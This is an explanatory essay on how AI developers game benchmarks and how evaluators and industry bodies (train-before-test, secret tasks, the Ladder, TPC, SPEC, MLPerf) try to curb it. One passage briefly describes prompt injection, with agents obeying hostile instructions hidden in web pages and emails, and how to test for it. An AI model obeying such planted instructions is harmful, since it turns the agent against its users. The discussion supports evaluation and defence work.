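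Developers can also choose what they say a benchmark measures. The makers of LiveCodeBench, the third most popular benchmark in the dataset, describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did the same. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, while xAI moved from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks increasingly serve as marketing as well as science. Their data support this for announcements, which are already marketing documents. Companies probably run many other tests internally, and those may guide research more than the ones they advertise.

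When companies choose their own tests, the race for rank that Chen and colleagues describe may weaken, since a company has no rival to overtake on a benchmark that only it reports. This also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which model is better.

### When competition makes models alike

The tests a company chooses may not match the abilities it chooses to improve. Raman and colleagues ask whether competing in the same ranking leads developers to build models with the same strengths. In their game, each developer divides its investment among several abilities and tries to win as many comparisons as possible for its money. Some developers gain more ability than others from the same investment.

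If all developers are equally good at improving each ability, the game has a stable outcome in which their models have the same mix of abilities. If each developer has an advantage in a different ability, they may specialise. In one example, two developers compete on two abilities that count equally, and each developer's investment is four times as productive in its better ability as in the other. Each puts one unit into its better ability and nothing into the other. Each then wins two thirds of the comparisons on its better ability and one third on the other.

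Neither developer has a reason to change how it spends its money. The last bit each spends on its better ability just pays for itself, while the first bit spent on the weaker one would recover only half its cost. At this level of investment, each would have a reason to spend on its weaker ability if that ability became more than half as productive as the better one.

Developers that use different methods can still end up with similar models when a ranking gives most of the weight to one ability. In another of their examples, one ability counts for 65% of the result. Both developers concentrate on it and end up with almost identical profiles, though their methods are quite different. One might license textbooks, for instance, while the other generates exercises.

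The researchers then examined arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 for 422 models from 59 organisations, across eight categories including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each developer's best model, they estimated and removed the effects of the developer's overall strength and of each category's average rating. The remaining differences showed the categories in which a developer did better or worse than expected.

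Developers kept some specialities. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. If each quarter had been an independent coin toss, fewer than one combination would have done this on average. Quarters aren't independent, because a model can remain a company's best for months and its successor may inherit much of its training data, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. For example, Cohere was consistently strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was weaker in English than its overall rating suggested. Google and Meta resembled each other, with relative strengths in creative writing and longer conversations and weaknesses in coding and mathematics. Specialisation across developers increased at first and later declined.

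Developers also tended to improve most where they were furthest behind. Each additional 10 points behind the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. A rating that was low by chance would tend to rise next time anyway, but the researchers' checks suggest that this doesn't explain the whole pattern.

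Diminishing returns could plausibly explain why developers catch up, since one that trails in coding may still have easy improvements to make there. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap in overall rating between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times, so the gaps didn't shrink only because a few companies entered more models.

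At the same time, OpenRouter traffic became less concentrated among a few developers. The effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The researchers calculated this number by squaring each developer's share of traffic, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Four developers with equal shares would give 4, while one with 70% and three with 10% each would give 1.9. App builders still preferred strong models, and models within 150 points of the arena leader accounted for 70% of the traffic that the researchers could match to arena ratings.

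Raman and colleagues say that these patterns don't show what leaderboards caused. Their method also can't detect the kind of similarity that critics have most reason to fear, because Arena ratings are relative and the calculation removes whatever all developers have in common in a category. If every company doubled its work on coding and neglected poetry to the same degree, the ratings and the measured specialities could stay the same.

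### A few shared targets or many private ones

The older study of datasets suggests that researchers were increasingly concentrating on a few tests, while the 2025 announcements suggest that companies are spread across hundreds. This doesn't show that concentration has reversed, because the study covers research papers up to 2020 and the announcements are corporate publicity.

Nearly half of the announcements reported the same mathematics contest, but most of the 231 benchmarks were each used by only one developer. A company has reason to report the few tests that readers expect and then add others that make its model look good. The arena data fit this well, since companies whose models are close in overall strength but differ in some specialities can compare them on common tests and use other tests to advertise the differences.

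The long list of benchmarks is also less varied than it looks. The 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics contests count as two benchmarks, but preparing a model for one also prepares it for the other. Even a hundred private tests would still pull research towards coding and mathematics if they covered only those subjects.

Leaderboard competition therefore most likely leads companies to invest heavily in the same few gradable subjects, recently including tasks for AI agents, with smaller differences in what else each company pursues. Raman and colleagues hope that users will be able to choose between strong models with distinct talents. That may happen for abilities that somebody measures, but every model could be weak in the same way at the rest, in which case switching supplier wouldn't help.

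### Languages, reliability and safety

Any published set of tests leaves some abilities unrewarded. Baack and colleagues class only one of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, MMMLU, as a test of performance in several languages, and it is a translation of MMLU. Answering a translated exam question correctly doesn't show that a model can handle the questions speakers of that language would ask. MMMLU ranked eighth in popularity among Western developers and 45th among Chinese ones.

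Arenas give developers a stronger reason to work on languages other than English, since users ask many of their questions in them, but speakers of less-used languages cast few votes. English is the only language among the eight categories that Raman and colleagues studied, so their results on catching up don't extend to languages such as Swahili or Tamil.

Reliability gets some attention. SimpleQA, which tests whether models answer short factual questions correctly, was the eighth most popular benchmark. But a customer may also need a model to do the same job correctly every day, and an average score can make a model look better at this than it is. An agent that succeeds at a daily task 90% of the time, with each day independent of the last, has only a 48% chance of getting through a week without a failure.

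Agents also need to ignore hostile instructions hidden in the web pages and emails they read, an attack known as prompt injection. None of the 231 benchmarks tested resistance to it, and none tested for social bias or other safety problems. The absence of safety results from announcements suggests that companies don't expect them to sell models. It doesn't show that companies neglect safety work, because developers usually report those results in model cards, technical documents that the study left out.

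Lotfi and colleagues think safety is poorly suited to traditional benchmarking. The answer to a mathematics problem is right whoever marks it, but people have to agree on what counts as safe before they can measure safety. A model that refuses every question about medicines might get full marks on one safety test but lose marks on another for withholding a warning that a patient needed. They also point out that higher scores went with real progress on earlier AI abilities, but nobody has established that this holds for safety.

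The objection is much weaker for narrow properties. A tester can plant a hostile instruction in an email and count how often a model obeys it, and each pass or fail is almost as clear as in arithmetic. So the difficulty of measurement can't explain why no developer included such a result in its 2025 announcements. A company may have seen little to gain from announcing its failure rate when its rivals didn't announce theirs.

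## Can a different test design remove the incentive?

Benchmark organisers can change the evaluation protocol, the rules for running the test, but they can't control what customers reward or which results companies announce. One option is to give every model the same practice before scoring it, so that a developer gains little from doing its own practice beforehand. Another is to stop developers from knowing what the test will contain.

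### Giving every model the same practice

Train-before-test requires a training set for the benchmark, separate from the test questions. The evaluator fine-tunes every model on that set in the same way before scoring it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had used this adjustment to compare older models with newer ones. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried it as a general way to rank models, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks.

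Each benchmark came with at least 1,000 training examples, and the researchers used up to 50,000. They trained each model for five passes through the data, at three learning rates (settings for how far each example shifts the model's parameters). They kept the version that did best on a separate validation set and scored it on the test. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

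The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure whether different benchmarks would now rank the models in the same order. Tau is the share of model pairs for which two benchmarks agree on which model is better, minus the share for which they disagree. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 without practice and 0.76 with it. Ties aside, this means two benchmarks ranked, on average, 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before practice and 12% after. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so the number ranked in opposite orders fell from about 440 to 220.

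Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. For NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Individual models also changed rank considerably. In one question-answering ranking, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B came about 50th, next to a version of GPT-2 with 335 million parameters. After practice, it came 14th.

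Zhang and colleagues also examined how many separate abilities the scores reflected. They used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores that accounted for the most variation between models. This combination explained 70% of the variance without practice and 86% with it. Among Qwen models alone, it explained 93%. Models trained with more computing power tended to score higher on it. Differences in what each model had practised apparently accounted for much of the seeming difference in their talents.

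Fine-tuning could have produced this agreement artificially, by making the models more alike. To check, the researchers measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, on documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen in pretraining. Among base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have revealed differences that already existed. For instruction-trained models the average was only 0.51, probably because instruction training raises benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

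Agreement was easier to reach in this study than it would be at the top of a commercial leaderboard. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test should rank the largest above the smallest. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The researchers also excluded six candidate benchmarks because of oddities during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. These exclusions may have favoured benchmarks where the method works. The results don't show whether equal practice would make benchmarks agree about the latest Claude, Gemini and GPT models.

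### Making it expensive to overtake

A more reliable ranking doesn't by itself stop developers from preparing for the test. Chen and colleagues had modelled a contest for rank that has no stable outcome when developers can overtake each other with little effort. To study preparation for the test, they added the evaluator's training to that contest.

The evaluator first gives every model Δ steps of practice. Each developer can add further effort *e* of its own, so a model's score becomes *v*(*θ*, Δ + *e*). Let *e*ᵣ(Δ) be the least extra effort that would lift the model in place *r* above the one ahead of it. No developer has a reason to prepare if, for every place below first,

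*c*(*e*ᵣ(Δ)) ≥ *R*ᵣ₋₁ − *R*ᵣ

The left side is the cost of overtaking. It never falls as Δ grows, because the paper assumes that practice has diminishing returns and that stronger models keep their advantage. The right side is the extra reward for the higher place, which the evaluator's training doesn't affect. Enough practice for everyone can therefore make the cost exceed the reward at every place. Zero extra effort is then the only stable outcome in pure strategies, the ranking follows latent capability, and further practice from the evaluator doesn't change either result.

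In the earlier example, model A led model B by 0.4 points, each step added 0.1 points and cost 1 unit, and first place was worth 60 units more than second. Suppose equal practice leaves the gap at 0.4 points but reduces the gain from each further step to 0.005 points for both models. B's developer would then need 81 steps to take first place, which would cost 81 units for a prize of 60, so the race would not start.

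Chen and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from their Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande. Without the evaluator's practice, 18 further training steps could change the ranking, but after the evaluator had given every model 3,000 steps of practice, changing it would take 384,668 further steps.

The estimate of 384,668 steps is an extrapolation from about 3,000 observed steps. The researchers fitted curves to their results and extended them to roughly 128 times the observed range, so a slight change in how a curve flattens could alter the estimate enormously. The fits do support the conclusion that overtaking becomes much harder, at least among models from one developer that differ this much in size.

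The same curves suggest that a very small amount of practice could be enough. The researchers assumed that a score, suitably rescaled, rises with the logarithm of practice. In the pair of neighbours that was hardest to stabilise, the weaker model learned about a third as fast as the stronger one and needed 13.7 steps to catch up. If both curves have the same floor and ceiling, the effort needed to catch up after Δ steps of shared practice is given by

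1 + Δ + *e* = 14.7 × (1 + Δ)³

After four steps of shared practice (Δ = 4), or 32 examples, the weaker model needs about 1,830 further steps to gain the higher place. This would deter its developer if that place is worth 1,000 steps of effort. Chen and colleagues reach the same figure for shared practice.

Thirty-two examples seem unlikely to be enough to rank competing commercial models. The formula contains a cube because the stronger model learns three times as fast. If both models learned equally fast, the evaluator would need about 72 steps, which is still a small number. If the weaker model learned faster, the theorem would no longer apply.

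Shared practice cancels the advantage of similar practice that a developer has already given its model, but developers could also adapt to the new protocol by building models that learn unusually quickly from the evaluator's training set. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can blur the difference between general ability and the capacity to adapt during the test. As long as customers look at ordinary scores, developers will keep preparing for those, regardless of any separate train-before-test ranking.

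### Closed models and missing training sets

The method's biggest practical limit is that evaluators must be able to train the models. Companies keep the weights of their leading models private, and some don't readily let outsiders fine-tune them even through a paid service. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for this and argue that train-before-test would give them a reason to make fine-tuning easier. That reason looks weak for a company whose closed model already sells well.

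Many benchmarks also lack suitable training data. AIME has no official training set, and MMLU's consists largely of reading-comprehension exercises. Zhang and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks include training data. Otherwise the evaluator must choose some, and that choice can greatly change the scores.

Wang and Heckel's reinforcement-learning method largely avoids this problem and needs only one question with a known answer. Changing that question altered a model's accuracy on MATH500 by less than one percentage point, far less than changing the training dataset did in ordinary fine-tuning. The method also made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA agree much more closely.

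They also tried the procedure on a benchmark of hospital cases, for which training data would have required expensive work by doctors. Base models did poorly at first, but after the procedure they were about as accurate as human doctors. Ordinary testing had evidently understated what these models could do. But the procedure doesn't help with closed models either.

Training also makes evaluation more expensive. Zhang and colleagues did about 4,400 training runs using three learning rates, all on fairly small models. They argue that evaluators could save money by using fewer benchmarks, since one ranking would now predict the others. For AI agents, though, evaluators would have to supply and run the kind of practice environments that developers spend heavily to build.

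Train-before-test also measures how well a model performs after fine-tuning, while many customers use models as sold. If two models are equally good after fine-tuning but only one follows instructions well as sold, someone who asks questions in a chat window should prefer that one. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records may not care. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using train-before-test alongside ordinary testing, as a measure of a model's potential.

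Train-before-test is therefore most useful for choosing an open model to adapt. It can't yet do much about competition between closed chatbots and agents, where the commercial rewards are largest.

### Hiding which tasks count

A secret test needs no access to the model's weights. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse such a test as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator announces how it will select and score tasks. The developer then builds a model, and the evaluator draws the tasks only after the model is built. A task can be anything from a single question to a whole benchmark.

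Society cares about a model's average performance across all the tasks people use it for, weighted by each task's importance. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks. The developer may know others from its customers or its own private tests.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer's score depends only on that list, so the developer will sacrifice any other ability whenever doing so raises the score. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed published list can guarantee the best result for society, because for any list they can construct an unlisted task that matters a great deal and calls for a different model. Their theorem shows only that a bad case exists for every list. A fixed list may still work well if practice on the listed tasks also improves the unlisted ones.

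Uncertainty about what a test covers can make the developer spread its effort more widely. Suppose it has 100 units of effort to divide between mathematics, coding and Swahili, which matter equally to users. Its score in each is the square root of the effort it spends there. If the published test covers only mathematics and coding, the developer spends 50 units on each. It scores 7.1 on both and 0 on Swahili, an average of 4.7.

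Now suppose the evaluator will draw a single task in secret, and the developer thinks all three are equally likely. The developer's best strategy is to spend a third of its effort on each, which raises its average to 5.8. The evaluator doesn't need a Swahili test, as long as the developer believes it might have one. But if the developer knows that the evaluator can test only mathematics and coding, a random draw between the two gives it no incentive to work on Swahili.

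The example also depends on diminishing returns. If performance rose in direct proportion to effort, the developer would put all 100 units into whichever task it considered most likely.

Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the true importance of each task. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and *B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. A secret test therefore works best when the developer knows what users need and assumes that the evaluator does too. A developer that expects the usual English-language exam questions will prepare for those, even if it hasn't seen the test.

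The researchers simulated the game using skills estimated from 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro. The evaluator had tests for only four of the eight skills. Under a random draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and could sample enough tasks came close to the best possible result. With a published list, it fell short however many tasks the evaluator published. The simulated developer always responds as the theory assumes, so the simulation can't show how real companies would behave.

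### What each round of results reveals

A score based on one secret task is too noisy to be much use. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the error is about 20 points with one task, 6 with 10 tasks and 2 with 100. But each task the evaluator publishes alongside the results also helps the developer predict the next test.

Truong and colleagues give an upper limit on the resulting loss:

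loss ≤ 4*B* · *m* / (*m* + *F*)

Here *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *F* is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 revealed in each round, the limit rises as follows:

| Rounds | Tasks revealed | Upper limit on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.04*B* |
| 10 | 100 | 0.36*B* |
| 33 | 330 | 0.99*B* |
| 34 | 340 | 1.01*B* |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.00*B* |

The loss can't exceed *B*, so the limit is uninformative once *m* passes *F*/3, which happens here in the 34th round, or after about eight months of weekly rounds. The formula also doesn't prove that the loss grows, because it is only an upper limit.

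To derive it, the researchers assume that the developer knows every possible task and starts with a correct view of how much each one matters. After *m* tasks, the developer gives a weight of *m*/(*m* + *F*) to the tasks it has seen and the rest to its original view. After 100 tasks, it still gives them a weight of only one eleventh. A real developer that had seen 100 mathematics questions in a row would probably change its view much faster.

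The theorem's wording doesn't match its proof on this point. As worded, the theorem gives the developer's original view the weight of a single observation, which would change the limit to 4*B* · *m*/(*m* + 1) and make it useless after the first task. The proof instead uses a weight of *F* observations. It is also looser than necessary by a factor of two, and a tighter version would remain informative until *m* reached *F*. The formula can illustrate how secrecy wears out, but it shouldn't be used to decide when to replace a test.

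The evaluator can slow the leak by using fewer tasks, but this makes the scores noisier. Truong and colleagues suggest a formula for balancing the leak against the noise. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks, scores have the same 20-point standard deviation, and the evaluator shifts a tenth of its selection towards neglected abilities each round. The formula gives about two tasks per round, which results in an error of 14 points, too large to rank close rivals.

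In the simulations, the loss kept growing when the evaluator always drew from the same narrow range of tasks. When the evaluator used user complaints or audits to find neglected abilities and added tests for them, the loss rose at first and then fell. But adding tests is slow. HELM, a collection of benchmarks run by Stanford University, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers elsewhere were producing hundreds a year.

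Secrecy can also make a benchmark worse if the secret questions emphasise different skills from those the benchmark is supposed to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated 13 benchmarks and found that making them private narrowed the gap between score and ability on some but widened it on others. Which ones got worse depended partly on settings the researchers chose by hand, so the simulation is better evidence that secrecy can widen the gap than of how often it does.

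### Limiting feedback with the Ladder

Even when the questions stay secret, a developer can learn about them from repeated scores, as Baidu could from ImageNet's server. On a secret test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a contestant who knows nothing could submit 250 sets of random answers, reverse the sets that score below 50%, and combine all 250 by majority vote. The combined answers would score about 65% on that test but only 50% on new questions.

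*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes releasing a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, so most random submissions reveal almost nothing. If the margin is one point and the previous best is 80, a submission that scores 80.6 still shows as 80. One that scores 81.4 shows as 81, because the system also rounds scores to the nearest point.

With *n* test questions and *k* submissions, the Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly as (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Under the usual system, which reports a rounded score for each submission, the error can grow with the square root of *k*. Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 could multiply the error by ten under the usual system, but would raise it only slightly under the Ladder.

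Blum and Hardt tested both systems with a deliberate attack. The usual leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. They then ran the Ladder on real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. It produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, so the protection had little downside. But that contest had little overfitting (adaptation to the particular test questions) anyway. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that a later analysis of more than 100 Kaggle contests also found little sign of severe overfitting.

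The Ladder is easier to defeat if one contestant controls several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The organisers would need about 30 times as much data against a team with 30 accounts, like Baidu's.

Reporting several scores for each model also weakens the protection. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% on mathematics and 90% on safety, a second has 40% on both, and a third has 90% on mathematics and 10% on safety. The first is best for someone who cares only about mathematics, the second for someone who weighs both equally, and the third for someone who cares only about safety. Each model therefore sets a record for some weighting of the two scores, and each record reveals a little about the test. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in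 the worst case, the number of test questions needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it matches the number needed when the leaderboard reports every result.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for choosing between two models' answers, then combined the rules by majority vote. They counted a false win whenever the result came first on the test questions but not on a held-out set. False wins occurred in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard reported only new records in the average score, and in 95.2% when it also showed task-by-task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than a company would normally make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary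 development causes the same problem.

The Ladder can't prevent training on the test task. A developer that practises on 100,000 multiple-choice questions can raise its score at the first attempt, without any feedback from the leaderboard.

### New questions and open problems

Replacing the questions regularly protects against both leaks and repeated attempts. Truong, Wang and colleagues recount in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older CodeForces problems and none of ten recent ones. An evaluator using only the old problems would have badly overrated the model.

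First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, uses ten new problems for each batch. For the third batch, in October 2026, five systems each had 24 hours to work without human help. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the anonymous solutions. ProofCouncil, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. A system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

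Afterwards, First Proof published the problems, solutions, referee reports and costs, so anyone can check the grading. It can do this because it will use new problems in January 2027. But ten problems are too few to tell strong systems apart, and a difference of two could easily be luck. ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more than in the previous batch, which may reflect better models or easier problems. A batch large enough to settle such questions would need many more experts.

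New questions don't discourage training on the test task, but practice at writing proofs is at least useful to mathematicians.

An evaluator can also use problems that nobody has solved. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Each problem is stated in the language of the proof checker Lean, and AI systems must prove or disprove the statement within a fixed budget. Once someone publishes a solution, that problem is no longer a fair test for later models. The approach also works only in fields where people can recognise a correct answer that they couldn't find themselves.

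### Public design with secret questions

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* recommends keeping a benchmark's questions and answers secret while publishing what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The main example it follows is the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly tests face-recognition software on secret images, which often stay secret after the test, and publishes detailed results.

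AI evaluators have more trouble keeping questions secret than the College Board does. A student leaves the exam room with a few half-remembered questions. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer can record them. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but its staff or another model may be able to work them out. Unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions, a single test run may expose them all.

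Developers can also learn from a public design what to practise. A large industry has coached students for the SAT for decades without needing to steal the questions. The recommendation therefore conflicts somewhat with *Strategic Evaluation*, by several of the same researchers, in which developers prepare broadly because they don't know which abilities the evaluator will test. An evaluator could publish a long list of abilities and keep secret which ones it will test each time, though developers would gradually learn its habits from the published results.

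When test questions are secret, outsiders also have to trust whoever holds them. Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards private and gives only broad descriptions of the tasks. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* warns that a company that runs a private test and sells services to AI developers might shape the test to suit its clients. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had done this.

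Mistakes are also harder for outsiders to find in a secret test. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It has published some examples but keeps nearly all the problems private. In June 2026 a major revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Public tests can also contain serious errors, as Humanity's Last Exam did, but FutureHouse could check its questions without asking permission.

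### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath also shows how much a secret test depends on who can see it. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's involvement until OpenAI announced o3, which set a record on the benchmark. The extent of OpenAI's access became the subject of a public dispute in January 2025, after the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

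Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with others. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying for them, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them this.

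Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted the organisation should have pushed harder for openness from the start, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders couldn't verify that OpenAI kept this promise. As he described it, the promise also didn't rule out other uses, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the problems.

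The problems that Epoch held back allow a partial check. By early 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the benchmark's easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions. If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the problems whose solutions the company held.

| OpenAI model and tier | Solutions held by OpenAI | Solutions held back by Epoch |
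| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

In FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro both did worse on the problems that OpenAI had than on those it didn't have, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. The GPT-5.4 Pro results come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which doesn't describe either of the differences it reports as statistically significant. The GPT-5.2 Pro results come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

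This evidence is reassuring but fairly weak. In the easier tiers, Epoch held back only 53 solutions, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage of more than 20 points. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty, which could explain the odd result in Tier 4. A better check would compare OpenAI's models with those of rivals that had no access. If the rivals' models showed the same gap, difficulty would probably be the cause.

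The check has since lost most of its value in Tier 4. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised problems, or 40 of the 41 private ones, so the model failed at most one problem that OpenAI hadn't seen.

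## Which rules and norms could reduce the pressure?

Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it wouldn't train on FrontierMath. Companies that sell computers and databases have competed on public benchmarks since the 1980s, and at first they too relied mostly on each other's word. They have since written rules against optimising only for the test, and AI developers could adopt some of these rules.

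### Oracle and the first ban on benchmark specials

In the mid-1980s, database vendors advertised how many bank transactions per second their products could process. Nobody supervised the tests, and vendors often dropped inconvenient requirements. Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in August 1988 to set common rules. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, required each vendor to publish its test data in a full disclosure report, which rivals could read and challenge.

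*Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) describes the dispute that exposed a gap in those rules. In April 1993 a consultancy, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database solely to raise its TPC-A results. Standish argued that a typical customer wouldn't use the option, so Oracle had violated the spirit of the TPC. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which mentioned neither the spirit of the TPC nor options of this kind. Shanley thinks this reply was somewhat justified, and the TPC never formally decided whether the accusation was right. AI developers can make the same defence when they prepare a model for a test without breaking a rule.

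In September 1993 the TPC passed Clause 0.2, which prohibits "benchmark specials", meaning products, technologies or prices whose main purpose is to improve a TPC result, without a corresponding benefit in real use. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new clause and had withdrawn all its results by October 1994.

TPC (2010) sets out how to judge whether a feature is a benchmark special on a later benchmark, TPC-C. The criteria include whether the feature is generally available, whether customers are using it, whether the vendor discourages its use, and whether it takes unusual skill to operate. A feature can be judged a special without failing every criterion. The TPC goes by the weight of the evidence and doesn't require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

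The TPC also began requiring vendors to pay for a TPC-licensed auditor to approve each result before publication, according to Tech Monitor. Until then, the TPC had mostly dealt with bad results after publication, when they could already have cost a rival some sales.

Some vendors then gamed the tests in less technical ways. TPC results include the system's price, and IT Jungle (2004) reports that some of the worst gaming on TPC-C involved pricing. In the early years, vendors had to include the cost of the terminals that real users would have needed, so they created special low-cost ones.

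The benchmarks still did some good. The best TPC-A result rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692 in a few years. Shanley attributes this partly to gamesmanship and poorly tuned early tests, but also to real improvements, including fixes for faults the benchmark had exposed.

### SPEC's tests for a narrow optimisation

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes benchmarks for processors. A tester uses a compiler to translate the source code of a fixed set of programs into instructions for the processor, then times the programs. A vendor can therefore improve its score with a compiler that works unusually well only on those programs.

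SPEC's rules for its 2026 processor benchmarks ban "specials", which are optimisations tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world software. An optimisation is a special if, for example, it recognises a SPEC program by name or depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark. It is not a special if it speeds up at least one independent real-world program by more than 1.75%, measured by comparing the median of 10 runs with the optimisation on and off. If an optimisation meets both tests or neither, SPEC looks at further evidence, such as whether it works on a broad class of programs.

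SPEC also limits tuning that is too broad to count as a special. Every published result must include a base score, for which the tester uses a common set of compiler settings for all the programs in a suite. The tester may add a peak score, with different settings for each program. A customer who doesn't want to tune each program separately can look at the base score.

SPEC requires testers to describe every condition that affects performance and to use components that ordinary customers can obtain. But it employs no independent auditors and assumes testers are honest. It encourages but does not require peer review, and it can order a new test if someone appears to have broken the rules.

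SPEC has enforced a similar rule against a large company. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example HPE Dell* quotes SPEC's ruling that an Intel compiler had used prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data to speed up one program in the 2017 benchmarks. SPEC stopped publishing results that relied on this optimisation and added a note to those already published. ServeTheHome found the note on a huge number of results. Evidently many vendors had benefited before SPEC ruled, even though outsiders could obtain and study the compiler.

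### Rivals as reviewers at MLPerf

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, not how capable the models are. MLPerf (2019) prohibited companies from building systems that detect the benchmark, store information about the test inputs or reuse saved answers. In the closed division, every company ran an equivalent model with weights that MLPerf supplied, so nobody could gain from better training data. Companies that wanted to retrain the model could enter an open division, whose results were labelled differently. The organisers simply asked companies not to pick out their luckiest runs, saying that doing so would sadden the MLPerf community.

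MLPerf's later submission rules require each company to hand over its code and results and to review at least one other company's submission. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. If discussion doesn't settle the objection, the submitters vote, and a company may vote on objections to its own entry. MLPerf accepts this conflict of interest because the company's competitors vote too. After the review, MLPerf publishes all the results and code at once.

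Under the *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022), an auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, connects to the machine, checks its hardware and software, and reruns some of the tests. The new results should come within about 2% of the published ones. To check for saved answers, the auditor can ask the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that actually runs the damaged model will be about as fast as before but give many more wrong answers, while one that returns saved answers would still get them right.

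### From compilers to training data

An outsider can switch off one optimisation in a compiler and time the difference, but only the developer of a closed model can remove a set of exercises from its training data and retrain it. Retraining a leading model would be extremely expensive, so the developer would probably have to use a much smaller one.

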